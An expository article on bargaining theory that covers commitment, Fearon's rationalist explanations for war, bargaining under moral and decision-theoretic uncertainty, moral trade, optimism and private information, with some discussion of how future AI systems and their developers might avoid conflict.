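# Bargaining between agents who disagree about values, fairness or decision theory

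## What bargaining is and what the parties can disagree about

Bargaining is how parties who could all gain from an agreement decide which one to make, or fail to decide. Economists study it in wage talks and house sales, political scientists in treaties and wars, and, more recently, computer scientists in software that negotiates for its owners. Theorists have been most interested in failures such as strikes, lawsuits and wars. These use up things that both sides wanted, and it is often easy to name a settlement that would have left each side better off.

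Ann and Bob jointly hold 100 units of a resource and can use none of it until they agree on a split. If they don't agree, they fight over it, and the fight destroys so much that each can expect to get only 10. Any split that gives each of them more than 10 is better for both than fighting, but they rank the splits in opposite orders because a unit more for Ann is a unit less for Bob. A situation like this, in which several deals would benefit everyone but the parties rank those deals differently, is called a bargaining problem. The payoffs they get without a deal, here 10 each, are the disagreement point. A deal is Pareto-efficient if no change could make one of them better off without making the other worse off. Splits of 60 and 40, 50 and 50, and 85 and 15 are all Pareto-efficient, but a deal that gives Ann 50 and Bob 40 and leaves 10 units unused is not. Efficiency rules out waste, but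 it doesn't help Ann and Bob choose among the splits that waste nothing.

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, described two individuals who have "the opportunity to collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one ...". The difficulty is in choosing among those ways, as Schelling (1960) explained in *The Strategy of Conflict*. Suppose Ann proposes 60 for herself and 40 for Bob. Bob would take 39 rather than fight, Ann would take 59 rather than fight, and each knows this about the other. The same holds at every split inside the range that both prefer to fighting, so someone would always retreat a little further if pushed. Schelling wrote, "There is no resting place." Each concedes only if they expect the other not to, and each one's expectation is about what the other expects.

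Schelling also used the word "bargaining" for much more than haggling in a market. He saw most conflicts as bargaining situations, because what each side can get depends heavily on what the other side does. The bargaining may be explicit, as when someone offers a concession, or tacit, as when an army occupies territory. If two trucks loaded with dynamite meet on a road wide enough for one, the drivers are bargaining over who backs up, even if neither speaks. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a post about how advanced AI systems might settle disputes, uses the word in this broad sense, with examples including algorithmic trading, litigation and norms for settling space.

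If the logic of the situation does not determine a split, a party can try to determine one by making a credible commitment, which is a binding restriction on its later behaviour that the other party can verify. In Schelling's example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can see that he would refuse it. But the seller can commit himself too. Schelling imagines the two bargaining by post, each able to sign a binding final offer before the other's letter arrives. If both sign, they are committed to incompatible positions and the sale fails, although both wanted it.

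### Bargaining problems and the Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma, probably the most familiar game in game theory, is a misleading guide to bargaining. In it, each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is the worst result for both. Ann and Bob are playing Chicken if each must ask for either 30 or 70 units, with any remainder shared equally. The table compares their payoffs (Ann's first) with those of a Prisoner's Dilemma that uses the same four numbers.

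| What they do | Chicken | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both yield | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Ann yields, Bob holds out | 30, 70 | 10, 70 |
| Ann holds out, Bob yields | 70, 30 | 70, 10 |
| Both hold out | 10, 10 | 30, 30 |

The only change is that the two lowest payoffs have traded places, but this makes the problem very different. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only one outcome, 50 each, is better for both players than mutual holding out. The players therefore agree on which outcome to aim for, but each needs assurance that the other will cooperate. A conditional commitment, "I will cooperate if and only if you do," provides that assurance. A player gains nothing by committing to hold out regardless, because the other player's best reply is to hold out too.

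In Chicken, both players prefer each of the other three outcomes to the fight, but Ann and Bob disagree about which of the three is best. An unconditional commitment can therefore greatly benefit the player who makes it. If Bob binds himself to ask for 70 and Ann learns of it in time, her best reply is to accept 30. She has the same reason to bind herself first. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, an essay on how AI systems might come into conflict, attributes collective action problems to nature and bargaining problems to other agents. Methods that solve the first kind of problem therefore need not solve the second.

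The difficulty can arise even when neither party is tempted to cheat. In the game Bach or Stravinsky, two friends want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses payoffs in which going to Bach together is worth 3 to the friend who prefers it and 2 to the other, going to Stravinsky together reverses these numbers, and going alone is worth 0 to either. Neither friend gains by breaking an agreement once they have made it, but they may still end up at different concerts because each held out for their favourite. They can avoid this by tossing a coin that both can see, which ensures that they go together and gives each an expected payoff of 2.5. The coin toss is appealing because the payoffs are symmetric. If Bach were instead worth 4 to the first friend and 1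 to the second, and Stravinsky 2 to each, Bach would give the larger total, Stravinsky would be better for the worse-off friend, and impartial principles would no longer all recommend a fair coin.

Stastny and colleagues criticize research on teaching machines to cooperate for mostly using games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a single outcome is clearly the cooperative one. The criticism seems fair, because a program that learns to cooperate in such games learns not to defect for its own gain. That is of little use when two programs, trained by different companies, both try to cooperate but aim for different cooperative outcomes.

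### Why anyone fights

The political scientist Fearon (1995) showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that, under fairly weak conditions, there is a deal that both sides prefer to a fight. Under those conditions, bargaining failure can't be explained by the old answer that no such deal exists.

In his argument, two states, A and B, dispute an issue that they can divide anywhere between 0 and 1, and A wants as large a share as possible. If they fight, A wins everything with probability *p*, and B wins everything otherwise. Fighting costs A an amount *c*<sub>A</sub> and B an amount *c*<sub>B</sub>. If both states are risk-neutral, fighting is worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B. So A prefers any share above *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to fighting, and B prefers any settlement that gives A less than *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Both prefer any deal between these two limits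 to war. The width of this range is *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, the total cost of the fight, so the range exists as long as fighting costs something.

Ann and Bob fit the scheme if each has an even chance of winning all 100 units and each loses 40 units by fighting. Each then expects 10 units from a fight (half of 100, minus 40), which is their disagreement point, and both prefer any split that gives Ann between 10 and 90 units. In Fearon's own example, the two sides dispute $100 and war costs each of them $20, so war is worth $30 to each. Both strictly prefer any whole-dollar split that gives each side between $31 and $69.

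The argument assumes that there is one true probability of victory and that the states know there is, even if their estimates of it differ. It also assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that the stake is divisible. Fearon defends the last assumption by pointing out that parties can usually make an indivisible thing divisible by paying cash, linking it to another issue, or drawing lots, as Mafia families apparently did with construction contracts. The quarrel that set off the Franco-Prussian war is a possible counterexample, because it was about which prince should take the Spanish throne and nobody considered having the candidates take turns. Where parties cannot divide the stake, Fearon suspects that the obstacle is usually domestic politics and not the stake itself.

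Much of the confusion that Fearon found in earlier writing comes from failing to distinguish between judging a choice ex ante, by what the agent knew when it chose, and judging it ex post, by how things turned out. A war can look like a worthwhile gamble to both sides ex ante, compared with the peace they have now, but ex post it is always wasteful, because they could have had the same final division without the losses of fighting. Fearon's puzzle is why they do not strike that bargain beforehand, since they know that war will bring such losses. Neither the gains each side expected from fighting nor the lack of a world government to stop them explains what was wrong with a deal that avoided these losses.

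Fearon accepts two main answers. A party may have private information about its strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it, as Ann does if Bob will offer more to a stronger opponent. Or a party may be unable to commit to a deal that it would later have an incentive to break. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war broke out is much like explaining why a coin came up heads.

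Fearon proves that the range of acceptable deals is never empty, but his proof also leaves open how two parties choose a deal within it. The more the parties would lose by fighting, the wider this range becomes. With Fearon's figure of 20 units lost per side, Ann could ask for almost 70 units and truthfully tell Bob that he would do worse by fighting. With 40 units lost per side, she could ask for almost 90. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that if conflict is bad enough, each side can ask for nearly everything and still present the deal as an improvement for everybody. It makes this point against the common view that very capable agents would never fight because fighting is wasteful.

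With the Chicken payoffs, this can end badly even if neither side miscalculates. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 60% chance that Ann will yield. Holding out then gets him 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 10 = 46 units on average, and yielding gets him 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 30 = 42, so he holds out. If Ann thinks the same of him, she holds out too, and each gets 10. Both chose well ex ante given their beliefs, though ex post each would have preferred to yield and get 30.

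### Four things to disagree about

So far, Ann and Bob's only conflict has been that each wants more of the same thing. They may also disagree about at least four things.

- The facts: each of them is 95% sure of winning the fight.
- Values: Ann wants the land for grazing, and Bob wants it left wild.
- The fair rule: Ann thinks that fairness means equal shares, while Bob thinks that the needier party should get more.
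- The right decision theory, that is, the right general account of which option is rational: faced with a threat that the other side has already locked in, Ann thinks it rational to give way, and Bob thinks it rational to follow the policy of refusal that would have looked best beforehand.

People can agree on any three of these and differ on the fourth. Two negotiators with identical forecasts and tastes may still have different ideas of a fair share. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement, meaning disagreement about which principle should select among mutually beneficial deals. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict between AI systems, also treats clashing starting beliefs and clashing rules for choosing a deal as separate causes of failure in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*. Two agents who agree on all four could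 still reason differently, because they could model the situation differently when they apply their shared decision theory.

Unlike the other disagreements on the list, differing values are as much a reason for making deals as an obstacle to them. In Nash's worked example, Bill and Jack barter. Jack owns a pen, a toy and a knife, which are worth 4 to him and 20 to Bill. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, which are worth 8 to him and 9 to Jack. If they swap everything, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. If they had valued all the goods in the same proportions, no swap could have helped both. They still have something to bargain over, because if Bill keeps the ball, he gains 14 and Jack gains 4. Both men would take either trade over none, but Bill prefers this one and Jack prefers the full swap. Similarly, if the land that Ann and Bob hold is part meadow and part marsh, it may be easier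 to divide because she loves grazing and he loves wild places. Differing values cause trouble when the parties want the same acre for different uses, or when one party minds what the other does with its share.

An agent's uncertainty about its own view is different from disagreement between agents. Suppose Ann and Bob each give even odds to equal shares and to shares by need as the correct account of fairness. They are both uncertain but do not disagree, and if they also handle their uncertainty in the same way, they will favour the same split. If instead Ann is certain of equal shares and Bob is certain of shares by need, they disagree completely, though neither has any doubt. Ann may also be uncertain about what Bob will accept, but that is uncertainty about a fact concerning Bob rather than about what is fair.

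Nash's assumptions exclude most of this. His bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's tastes, and he thought it reasonable to suppose that such people would agree on the outcome that a sound theory picks out as fair. But if they don't both accept the same theory, their rationality no longer guarantees agreement. It is then unclear whether parties who disagree about facts, values, fairness or rational choice can still reach deals, and whether greater skill would ensure that they do. Center on Long-Term Risk argues that it would not, and that even a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev could not have been sure of settling the Cuban Missile Crisis. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but finds the usual arguments for that expectation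 unconvincing.

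## When an agent is unsure of its own values or decision theory

Ann can know exactly how much of the resource she would lose in a fight and still not know how bad the fight would be. She may wonder whether standing up to an unjust demand is worth something in itself, or whether violence is so wrong that no prize could justify it. She is then unsure of her values, and she has to decide which deals to accept before she has resolved that doubt.

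### Weighing the views by credence

Suppose Ann has a credence of 0.7 (she is 70% confident) in a view on which resistance is honourable, so a fight is worth 40 units to her. She has a credence of 0.3 in a view on which resistance has no special value and a fight is worth 0. According to Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, the most popular rule for such cases is to multiply each option's value on each view by the credence in that view, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. A gambler would treat uncertainty about dice the same way.

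By this rule, fighting is worth 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 0 = 28 to Ann. If each unit is worth 1 on both views, she accepts any share above 28 units. If she were certain of the first view, she would accept only a share above 40 units.

Suppose instead that on the second view violence is a grave wrong and a fight is worth −100. The total becomes 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 100 = −2. Ann will then accept an offer of nothing from Bob, and would even give him almost 2 units to avoid the fight, even though she thinks it 70% likely that she ought to refuse anything below 40.

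Doubt moves Ann's threshold to somewhere between those her separate views would give her. This can make her harder to satisfy, for example if she was sure that fighting was worthless and then began to suspect that it was worth 40. But if the main attraction of a fight is the prize, the fight can't be worth much more than the whole prize, while there is no similar limit on how bad it might be. An agent who takes many moral views seriously will therefore often be more willing to settle than one who is sure that fighting is acceptable.

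This helps the parties reach a deal. Suppose Bob accepts any split that leaves him more than 10 units. If Ann is certain of the first view, they can agree on a share for her between 40 and 90. If she has credence 0.3 in the view on which a fight is worth 0, the range widens to 28 to 90, so an offer of 35 leads to a deal instead of a fight. But her doubt also makes her easier to exploit. If Bob knows about it, he has no reason to offer more than 29, and he has a reason to try to increase it. In the version with −100, each 0.1 of credence he shifts from the first view to the second lowers her threshold by another 14 units.

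### Why the views need a common scale

The figure of −100 depends on an unstated assumption that a unit matters as much on Ann's second view as on her first. Ann can use her second view to rank outcomes and gambles over outcomes. From those rankings she can work out, for example, that the step from getting nothing down to fighting is ten times as large as the step from getting nothing up to 10 units. But the rankings don't determine how much a unit matters on the second view compared with the first.

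Suppose instead that we multiply every value on the second view by *k*. The second view still ranks every outcome and gamble the same way, but Ann's threshold becomes (28 − 30*k*) / (0.7 + 0.3*k*).

| How much a unit counts on the second view, relative to the first | Smallest share Ann accepts (rounded) |
|---|---|
| One tenth as much | 34 |
| Half as much | 15 |
| The same | −2 |
| Twice as much | −25 |

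The threshold approaches 40 as *k* shrinks and −100 as *k* grows. Ann can't use the expected-value rule to decide until *k* is fixed, and many philosophers doubt that there is any fact about how a unit of value on one moral theory compares with a unit on another. One proposal is to stipulate the scale, for instance by rescaling each theory's values so that the gap between its best and worst available options is the same for every theory.

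Ann could avoid the problem by acting on whichever view she finds most likely, which would put her threshold back at 40. But she would then ignore the stakes, and her choice would depend on how she counts views. If she noticed that her first view came in three slightly different versions and divided the 0.7 equally among them, each version would have about 0.23, and the view that condemns violence would become the most likely even though her opinions had not changed.

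### Bargaining between the views inside one agent

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt looked for a rule that is sensitive to credences but needs no common scale. They treat an agent's moral views as if they were parties to a bargain, and they settle the bargain by Nash's rule, which picks the deal with the largest product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. To let more credible views count for more, they raise each gain to the power of the agent's credence in that view. If *u<sub>i</sub>*(*a*) is the value of option *a* on view *i*, *d<sub>i</sub>* is the value of the disagreement point on that view, and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the credence, the agent picks the option that maximises

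(*u*<sub>1</sub>(*a*) − *d*<sub>1</sub>)<sup>*p*<sub>1</sub></sup> × (*u*<sub>2</sub>(*a*) − *d*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>*p*<sub>2</sub></sup> × …

Doubling every value on the second view multiplies this product by the same number for every option, so it can't change which option comes first. The same option also comes first if Ann splits a view into several identical copies, because the copies' exponents add up to the original credence.

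The disagreement point is hard to define here. When Ann and Bob fail to agree, they fight, but nothing in particular happens when Ann can't reconcile two of her own views. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that bargaining is only a metaphor in this case, and they consider several candidates for the disagreement point. One combines the worst available result according to each view. Another is a lottery that selects each view's favourite option with a probability equal to the agent's credence in that view. A third is an outside default, such as doing nothing.

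The choice of disagreement point can change which option wins, as an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt shows. Abdullah gives out grants and divides his credence equally between a utilitarianism that counts all animals and one that counts only humans. He can fund cash for poor communities (worth 10 on both views), leaflets promoting veganism (20 on the first view and 0 on the second), or eradicating a disease that mostly affects humans but also harms some animals (15 and 9). A fourth applicant proposes to inject rats with random chemicals (−50 and 0). If the disagreement point combines the worst results among the first three proposals, 10 and 0, the disease project wins with a product of gains of 5 × 9 = 45, because each of the others brings no gain on one of the views. If the rat experiment counts too, the disagreement point drops to −50 and 0. Cash then wins with 60 × 10 = 600 against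 65 × 9 = 585 for the disease project, even though nobody would choose the rat experiment. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take this as a reason to ignore options that are worse than another option on every view when setting the disagreement point. The expected-value rule has a similar weakness if the agent sets the common scale by the spread of the available options, and the same remedy works there.

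Bargaining between Ann's views leads to quite different choices from the expected-value rule. Suppose Bob offers her 30 units, take it or leave it. Fighting is better on her first view (40 against 30), and accepting is better on her second. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that, with two options, two opposed views and the worst result on each view as the disagreement point, the bargaining solution is a lottery that gives each view's preferred option a probability equal to the credence in that view. Ann should therefore fight with probability 0.7 and accept with probability 0.3, whether a fight is worth 0 or −100 on the second view. Bob can't exploit her horror of violence as he could before, but Ann now risks a fight that is a catastrophe on one of her views. If the disagreement point were fighting instead, she would fight for certain, because every alternative is worse on the first view.

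Stakes do affect the result when there are more options. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a budget to reducing the risk of human extinction or to local homeless people. She divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The table lists the value of each combination of choices under both views, with the utilitarian value first.

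| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Give to extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Give to homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny makes the two decisions together, the rule picks letting two die and giving to extinction risk. Each view gets nearly everything it could, because the choice follows it on the issue it ranks as more important. If she makes the decisions one at a time, each has two options and the two views are opposed, so the rule has her toss a fair coin for each. The two tosses are worth an average of 0 on each view, while the combined choice is worth 9 on each. The result therefore depends on how many decisions Jenny groups together, and there is no natural place to stop short of including every decision in her life. Trading one issue for another is useful in negotiation, but a rule for one person's choices should not change its advice because she considers more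 decisions at once.

The bargaining rule also favours compromise, though this may be less of an advantage than it first seems. James has a fixed sum to give and can't decide between charities for poor people and charities for animals. If each extra pound does as much good as the last, the expected-value rule requires him to give everything to one cause, unless the two have exactly equal expected value. Many people would rather divide the money, and under the bargaining rule James should divide it in proportion to his credences. But the rule ranks this split equally with tossing a coin weighted by his credences and giving the whole sum to the winner, since the expected result on each view is the same. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split the money would be just as happy with the coin. If they are right, the rule recommends splitting for the wrong reason.

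They tentatively conclude that the bargaining approach is worse than at least one version of the expected-value rule. They think the best hope for resisting this conclusion is that the expected-value rule is prone to fanaticism, where a view that the agent barely believes determines what it does because the stakes on that view are enormous. For example, a 1% credence that a fight is worth −10,000 would push Ann's threshold from 40 to about −60 under the expected-value rule. Bargaining between views is more resistant to fanaticism, though not immune. An unlikely view can still prevail if the disagreement point is terrible on the likely view and barely worse than the alternatives on the unlikely one, because the likely view then has a weak bargaining position. Resistance to fanaticism probably matters more for an agent that expects to meet opponents like Bob than for a solitary chooser, since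 an opponent can seek out the unlikely view and build a threat around it.

### Doubt about the right decision theory

Ann may also be unsure which decision theory to follow. Causal decision theory recommends the option that is likely to cause the best outcome, and evidential decision theory recommends the option that would be the best news. Their recommendations differ in Newcomb's problem, where a very reliable predictor offers Ann an opaque box and a transparent box containing $1,000. The opaque box contains $1 million if the predictor expected Ann to take only that box, and nothing if it expected her to take both. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the contents are already fixed and Ann gets $1,000 more by taking both. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, because doing so is strong evidence that it contains $1 million.

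MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, argued that people's reactions to such cases depend on the stakes. In one of his variants, the opaque box may hold the means to save a million lives and the transparent box holds a stick of gum, so taking the gum too seems reckless. In another, the transparent box certainly saves a million lives, and the opaque box, if full, saves another million and adds a stick of gum. Here it seems reckless not to take the transparent box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes in both variants, and evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, so neither explains both reactions. MacAskill's explanation is that people hedge. They weight each option's value under each decision theory by their credence in that theory, and choose the option with the highest total.

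MacAskill used this to defend the causal theory. He estimated that the stakes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem are about 99 times higher for the evidential theory, so even someone with 2% credence in it should take one box. The common intuition in favour of one box is therefore weak evidence that the evidential theory is true.

Someone who is unsure which decision theory is right should presumably also be unsure whether to hedge between them, and would need a third theory to handle that doubt, then a fourth, and so on. MacAskill replies that this objection would also count against ordinary decision theory, because taking account only of doubt about the facts is just as arbitrary. He adds that the higher-level theories will often agree, which lets the agent stop. This second reply works less well when one of those theories says to act on whichever decision theory the agent thinks most likely,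 because that rule disagrees with hedging exactly when an unlikely theory has high stakes.

In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues call the regress a major challenge but assume that it has a solution. They argue that an altruist should usually act on the evidential theory even if she thinks it is probably false. In their example, one box certainly contains one dose of a life-saving cure, and a second box contains ten doses if a 99% reliable predictor expected the agent to take only the second box. Taking only the second box is better by 8.8 expected lives on the evidential theory, while taking both is better by one life on the causal theory. If the agent had 1% credence in the evidential theory, hedging would favour taking only the second box if the 8.8-life advantage were more than 11.25 times as large.

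The stakes on the evidential theory may rise by that factor if many people elsewhere or in the future reason as the agent does and face similar choices. Her taking one box is then evidence that they will too, and an altruist cares about the lives they save. The stakes on the causal theory stay the same, because she has no influence on those people. If her choice made it only 1% more likely that each of them takes one box, 1,025 such people would be enough. MacAskill and colleagues cite an estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10<sup>16</sup> future lives.

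The argument avoids much of the difficulty that arises when comparing moral views on a common scale. The two decision theories differ in which probabilities they use, not in how good they take the outcomes to be, so MacAskill and colleagues assign each outcome the same value under both.

A more serious difficulty is that some people who reason like the agent may want the opposite of what she wants. MacAskill and colleagues imagine an evil twin who makes the same choice as the agent but gives the proceeds to a charity that undoes her charity's work. If he gives half as much as she does, he halves the stakes on the evidential theory. They reply that the good and evil twins are very unlikely to cancel out exactly. But the stakes depend on what the agent believes, and if she has no idea which group is larger, the expected effects cancel even though the true numbers almost certainly don't. The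 wager therefore works only if she has some reason to think that people who reason alike also tend to want the same things. That is plausible for people of similar upbringing, but much less plausible for every reasoner in a vast universe.

Hedging between decision theories can make Ann less willing to settle. Suppose Bob has bound himself to demand 70, so that she gets 30 if she yields and 10 if she fights. Yielding is better by 20 units if she counts only the effects from now on. But suppose refusal is better by 60 under a theory that evaluates whole policies, because people make fewer such demands of someone they expect to refuse. Ann should then refuse if her credence in that theory is above one quarter. If she wants the units for a cause, and many others who share both the cause and her way of reasoning face similar demands, the wager could justify refusal at a far smaller credence. If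 Bob reasons the same way about his own refusals, he and Ann will fight.

### Trading across moral views

Two people certain of different moral views can also do better by making a deal. Ord's *Moral Trade* describes exchanges after which both parties think that the world is better or that they have met their obligations more fully. In one example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul cares most about poverty. Paul gives up meat, and in return Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. She would not have given that much for the sake of poverty alone, but by her standards the deal roughly doubles what she achieves for animals at a modest cost.

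Neither of them has to doubt their own view or accept the other's. The trade also doesn't have to serve anyone's private interests. In *Counterfactual Trust*, jefftk (2014) points out that a similar exchange would be a bad deal for two selfish people, since one gives up money and the other gives up meat. The exchange is worthwhile only when each person counts what they think is good for others.

Moral trades need two kinds of trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul will stop eating meat, which she can't easily check. She also has to believe that he wouldn't have stopped without the deal, which is harder to check because nobody can observe what he would have done. Paul has a reason to hide any sympathy he already has for her cause.

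A moral trade is still a bargaining problem. If Paul would give up meat for any donation above 0.5% of Victoria's income, and she would pay up to 3%, every figure in between is better than no deal for both of them by their own moral standards. They can still fail to agree on one, as Ann and Bob can. Someone who believes that animals or the poor are at stake may also find it harder to concede than someone bargaining for himself.

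### Not knowing which side one will be on

Victoria and Paul can haggle because each knows which figures are good for their own cause. Young, a scholar of international agreements, argued in 1989 that negotiators who lack this kind of knowledge are less likely to reach a stalemate, though they may miss some of the possible gains. In a passage that the Center on Long-Term Risk quotes, he says that negotiators who know the full set of efficient deals turn at once to tactics and commitments that might secure the one they like best. Those who don't know it have to explore together to find deals that help both sides.

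The Center on Long-Term Risk applies this to companies whose AI systems may one day bargain with each other. The companies could agree in advance on compatible ways of bargaining, but each arrangement will favour someone. Today's developers know less than their successors will about what their companies will want, which bargaining rule would suit them, and what each arrangement would lead to. They can be much surer that a destructive conflict would be bad. The differences between arrangements therefore look small to them compared with the harm of having no arrangement.

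The game of Bach or Stravinsky shows the effect. A player who knows that one arrangement will give her 3 and the other 2 can gain 1 by insisting on the first. If she thinks there is only a 60% chance that the first is better for her, its expected value is 2.6 and the other's is 2.4. She can then gain only 0.2 by insisting on the first, and she still gets 0 if the players fail to coordinate.

This gives developers a reason to agree early, but only while they don't know which side they will be on. A company with a clear lead, or with a firm idea of which rule favours the stronger party, already roughly knows. The Center on Long-Term Risk does not think agreement is assured, particularly if developers have to commit at the same time or if each hopes to win better terms later by holding out now.

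Experiments on legal settlements give some evidence that people are more likely to settle if they learn late which side they are on. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) reviewed studies they ran with colleagues. In the best known of these, pairs of students played the plaintiff and the defendant in a case based on a real collision between a motorcycle and a car. Both read the same evidence, guessed what a judge had awarded, and then tried to settle, with real money at stake. Delay cost both of them money, and if they failed to settle, the judge's award decided what the defendant paid. Of the pairs who learned their roles before reading the evidence, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned their roles afterward.

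Every pair knew their roles by the time they bargained, so ignorance of their interests at the table can't explain the difference. Babcock and Loewenstein attribute it to selective evaluation of the evidence. People who already knew their side gave more weight to whatever supported it, and came to the negotiation with different ideas of a fair settlement. Young's negotiators and the AI developers benefit instead from not yet knowing what to push for, so the experiments support the developer argument only indirectly. They suggest that parties who form their idea of a fair deal before they know their side will disagree less, even after each learns what it stands to gain.

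## Different beliefs about the facts

The students who played plaintiff and defendant disagreed about a fact, namely what the judge had awarded. Such a disagreement can leave no split that both sides would accept, even if they want the same things and have the same idea of fairness.

Suppose Ann thinks she would win the fight for the 100 units with probability *p*, and Bob thinks he would win it with probability *q*. If they agreed about the odds, *p* and *q* would add up to 1. The excess, *p* + *q* − 1, measures how optimistic the two of them are when taken together. If fighting costs Ann *c*<sub>A</sub> units and Bob *c*<sub>B</sub>, she expects 100*p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> from a fight and he expects 100*q* − *c*<sub>B</sub>. No split can satisfy both if these expectations add up to more than 100, which happens when

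*p* + *q* − 1 > (*c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>) / 100

If *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.6, their combined optimism is 0.3. If fighting costs each of them 10 units, Ann expects 60 from a fight and Bob expects 50, which adds up to more than the 100 units they have to divide. If fighting costs each of them 20, they expect 50 and 40, and both would rather accept any split that gives Ann between 50 and 60 units than fight. Fearon showed that some split is better for both sides than fighting given the true odds, but Ann and Bob have to decide using the odds they believe.

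*Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz 2010), a survey of this research, gives the same condition for lawsuits. A trial, like a war in Fearon's account, is always wasteful ex post, but the two sides go to court because they disagree about what the verdict will be.

Andreoni and Madoff, whose analysis Yildiz describes, found that optimism is a bigger obstacle to settlement when the winner takes everything. Suppose Ann expects a judge to be 60% convinced of her case, and Bob expects the judge to be only 45% convinced. If the judge awards all 100 units to the side with the better case, each is certain of getting everything. If the judge instead divides the units in proportion to how convinced he is by each side, Ann expects 60 and Bob expects 55, so a deal is possible once the trial costs them more than 15 units in total. Real disputes don't always fit this pattern. Farber and Bazerman found more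 settlements when an arbitrator has to pick one side's final offer than when he can choose any award, and they argued that optimism alone can't explain this.

### When one side knows something the other doesn't

Ann's 0.7 may be based on something Bob hasn't seen, such as a new weapon. If she shows it to him, he may lower his own estimate and accept a smaller share. But if she can only tell him about it, he has reason to doubt her because, as Fearon described, she has a motive to exaggerate.

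Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that private information of this general kind can make some inefficiency unavoidable. In their model, a seller owns one indivisible object and a buyer may want it. Each knows what the object is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other. The theorem assumes that

- both are risk-neutral, and their values come from independent distributions, each with positive density throughout an interval;
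- the two intervals overlap, so that a trade might or might not benefit both;
- either can walk away after learning their own value;
- nobody outside the bargain adds money to it.

Under these assumptions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does.

It is hard to give both sides a reason to be honest. One way is for the buyer to pay whatever value the seller states, and for the seller to receive whatever value the buyer states. The buyer then has no reason to understate his value, and the seller has no reason to overstate hers, because neither can change their own price. But whenever they ought to trade, the buyer's value is higher than the seller's, so the seller would have to receive more than the buyer pays, and somebody else would have to make up the difference.

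Suppose that each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the buyer and seller always traded when the buyer's value was higher, the expected gain would be 1/6. No procedure can achieve more than 9/64, about 84% of that. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that a simple procedure studied by Chatterjee and Samuelson reaches this maximum. The buyer and seller each name a price simultaneously, and if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. In the equilibrium that reaches 9/64, both shade their prices, and they trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. For example, a seller with a value of 0.4 asks for about 0.52 and a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers about 0.48, so they miss a trade worth 0.2.

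How much of the possible gains from trade buyers and sellers lose because of private information depends on the distributions of their values. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) proved that they lose at most half if the seller's median value is below the buyer's.

The theorem applies to Ann and Bob only if the intervals overlap. If everyone knows that neither could expect more than 45 units from a fight, both will accept an even split whatever they privately know, so they can settle without revealing anything. The theorem becomes relevant when a very strong Ann might face a very strong Bob and no single split would satisfy both.

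It also assumes that the parties can't prove what they know. If Ann can let Bob inspect the weapon, that removes the problem and leaves them with an ordinary dispute over shares. But some advantages disappear when they are disclosed, and a plan for a surprise attack, for example, is worth much less after Bob has read it.

### When the parties start from different priors

Suppose Ann and Bob have told each other everything they know, and she still gives an event a probability of 0.7 while he gives it 0.6. In 1976 Aumann proved that this can't happen if they have the same prior (their probabilities before seeing any evidence) and update it by Bayes' rule. Under those conditions, their current probabilities for the event must be equal if they are common knowledge, meaning that each person knows both numbers, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

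An urn example from *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015) helps to explain why. Suppose one ball in ten is white. Ann and Bob each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back, and then estimate the probability that they drew an even number of white balls between them. Ann has drawn a white ball, so the number is even only if Bob's is white too, and she says 10%. Bob has drawn a black ball, so the number is even only if Ann's is black too, and he says 90%. Once they hear each other's answers, Ann can infer that Bob's ball was black and Bob can infer that Ann's was white. They now know that they drew exactly one white ball, so both say 0%. Their new answer is lower than either of the first two because each of them could work out the other's evidence from the other's estimate. In more complicated cases they may need several rounds of answers before they agree.

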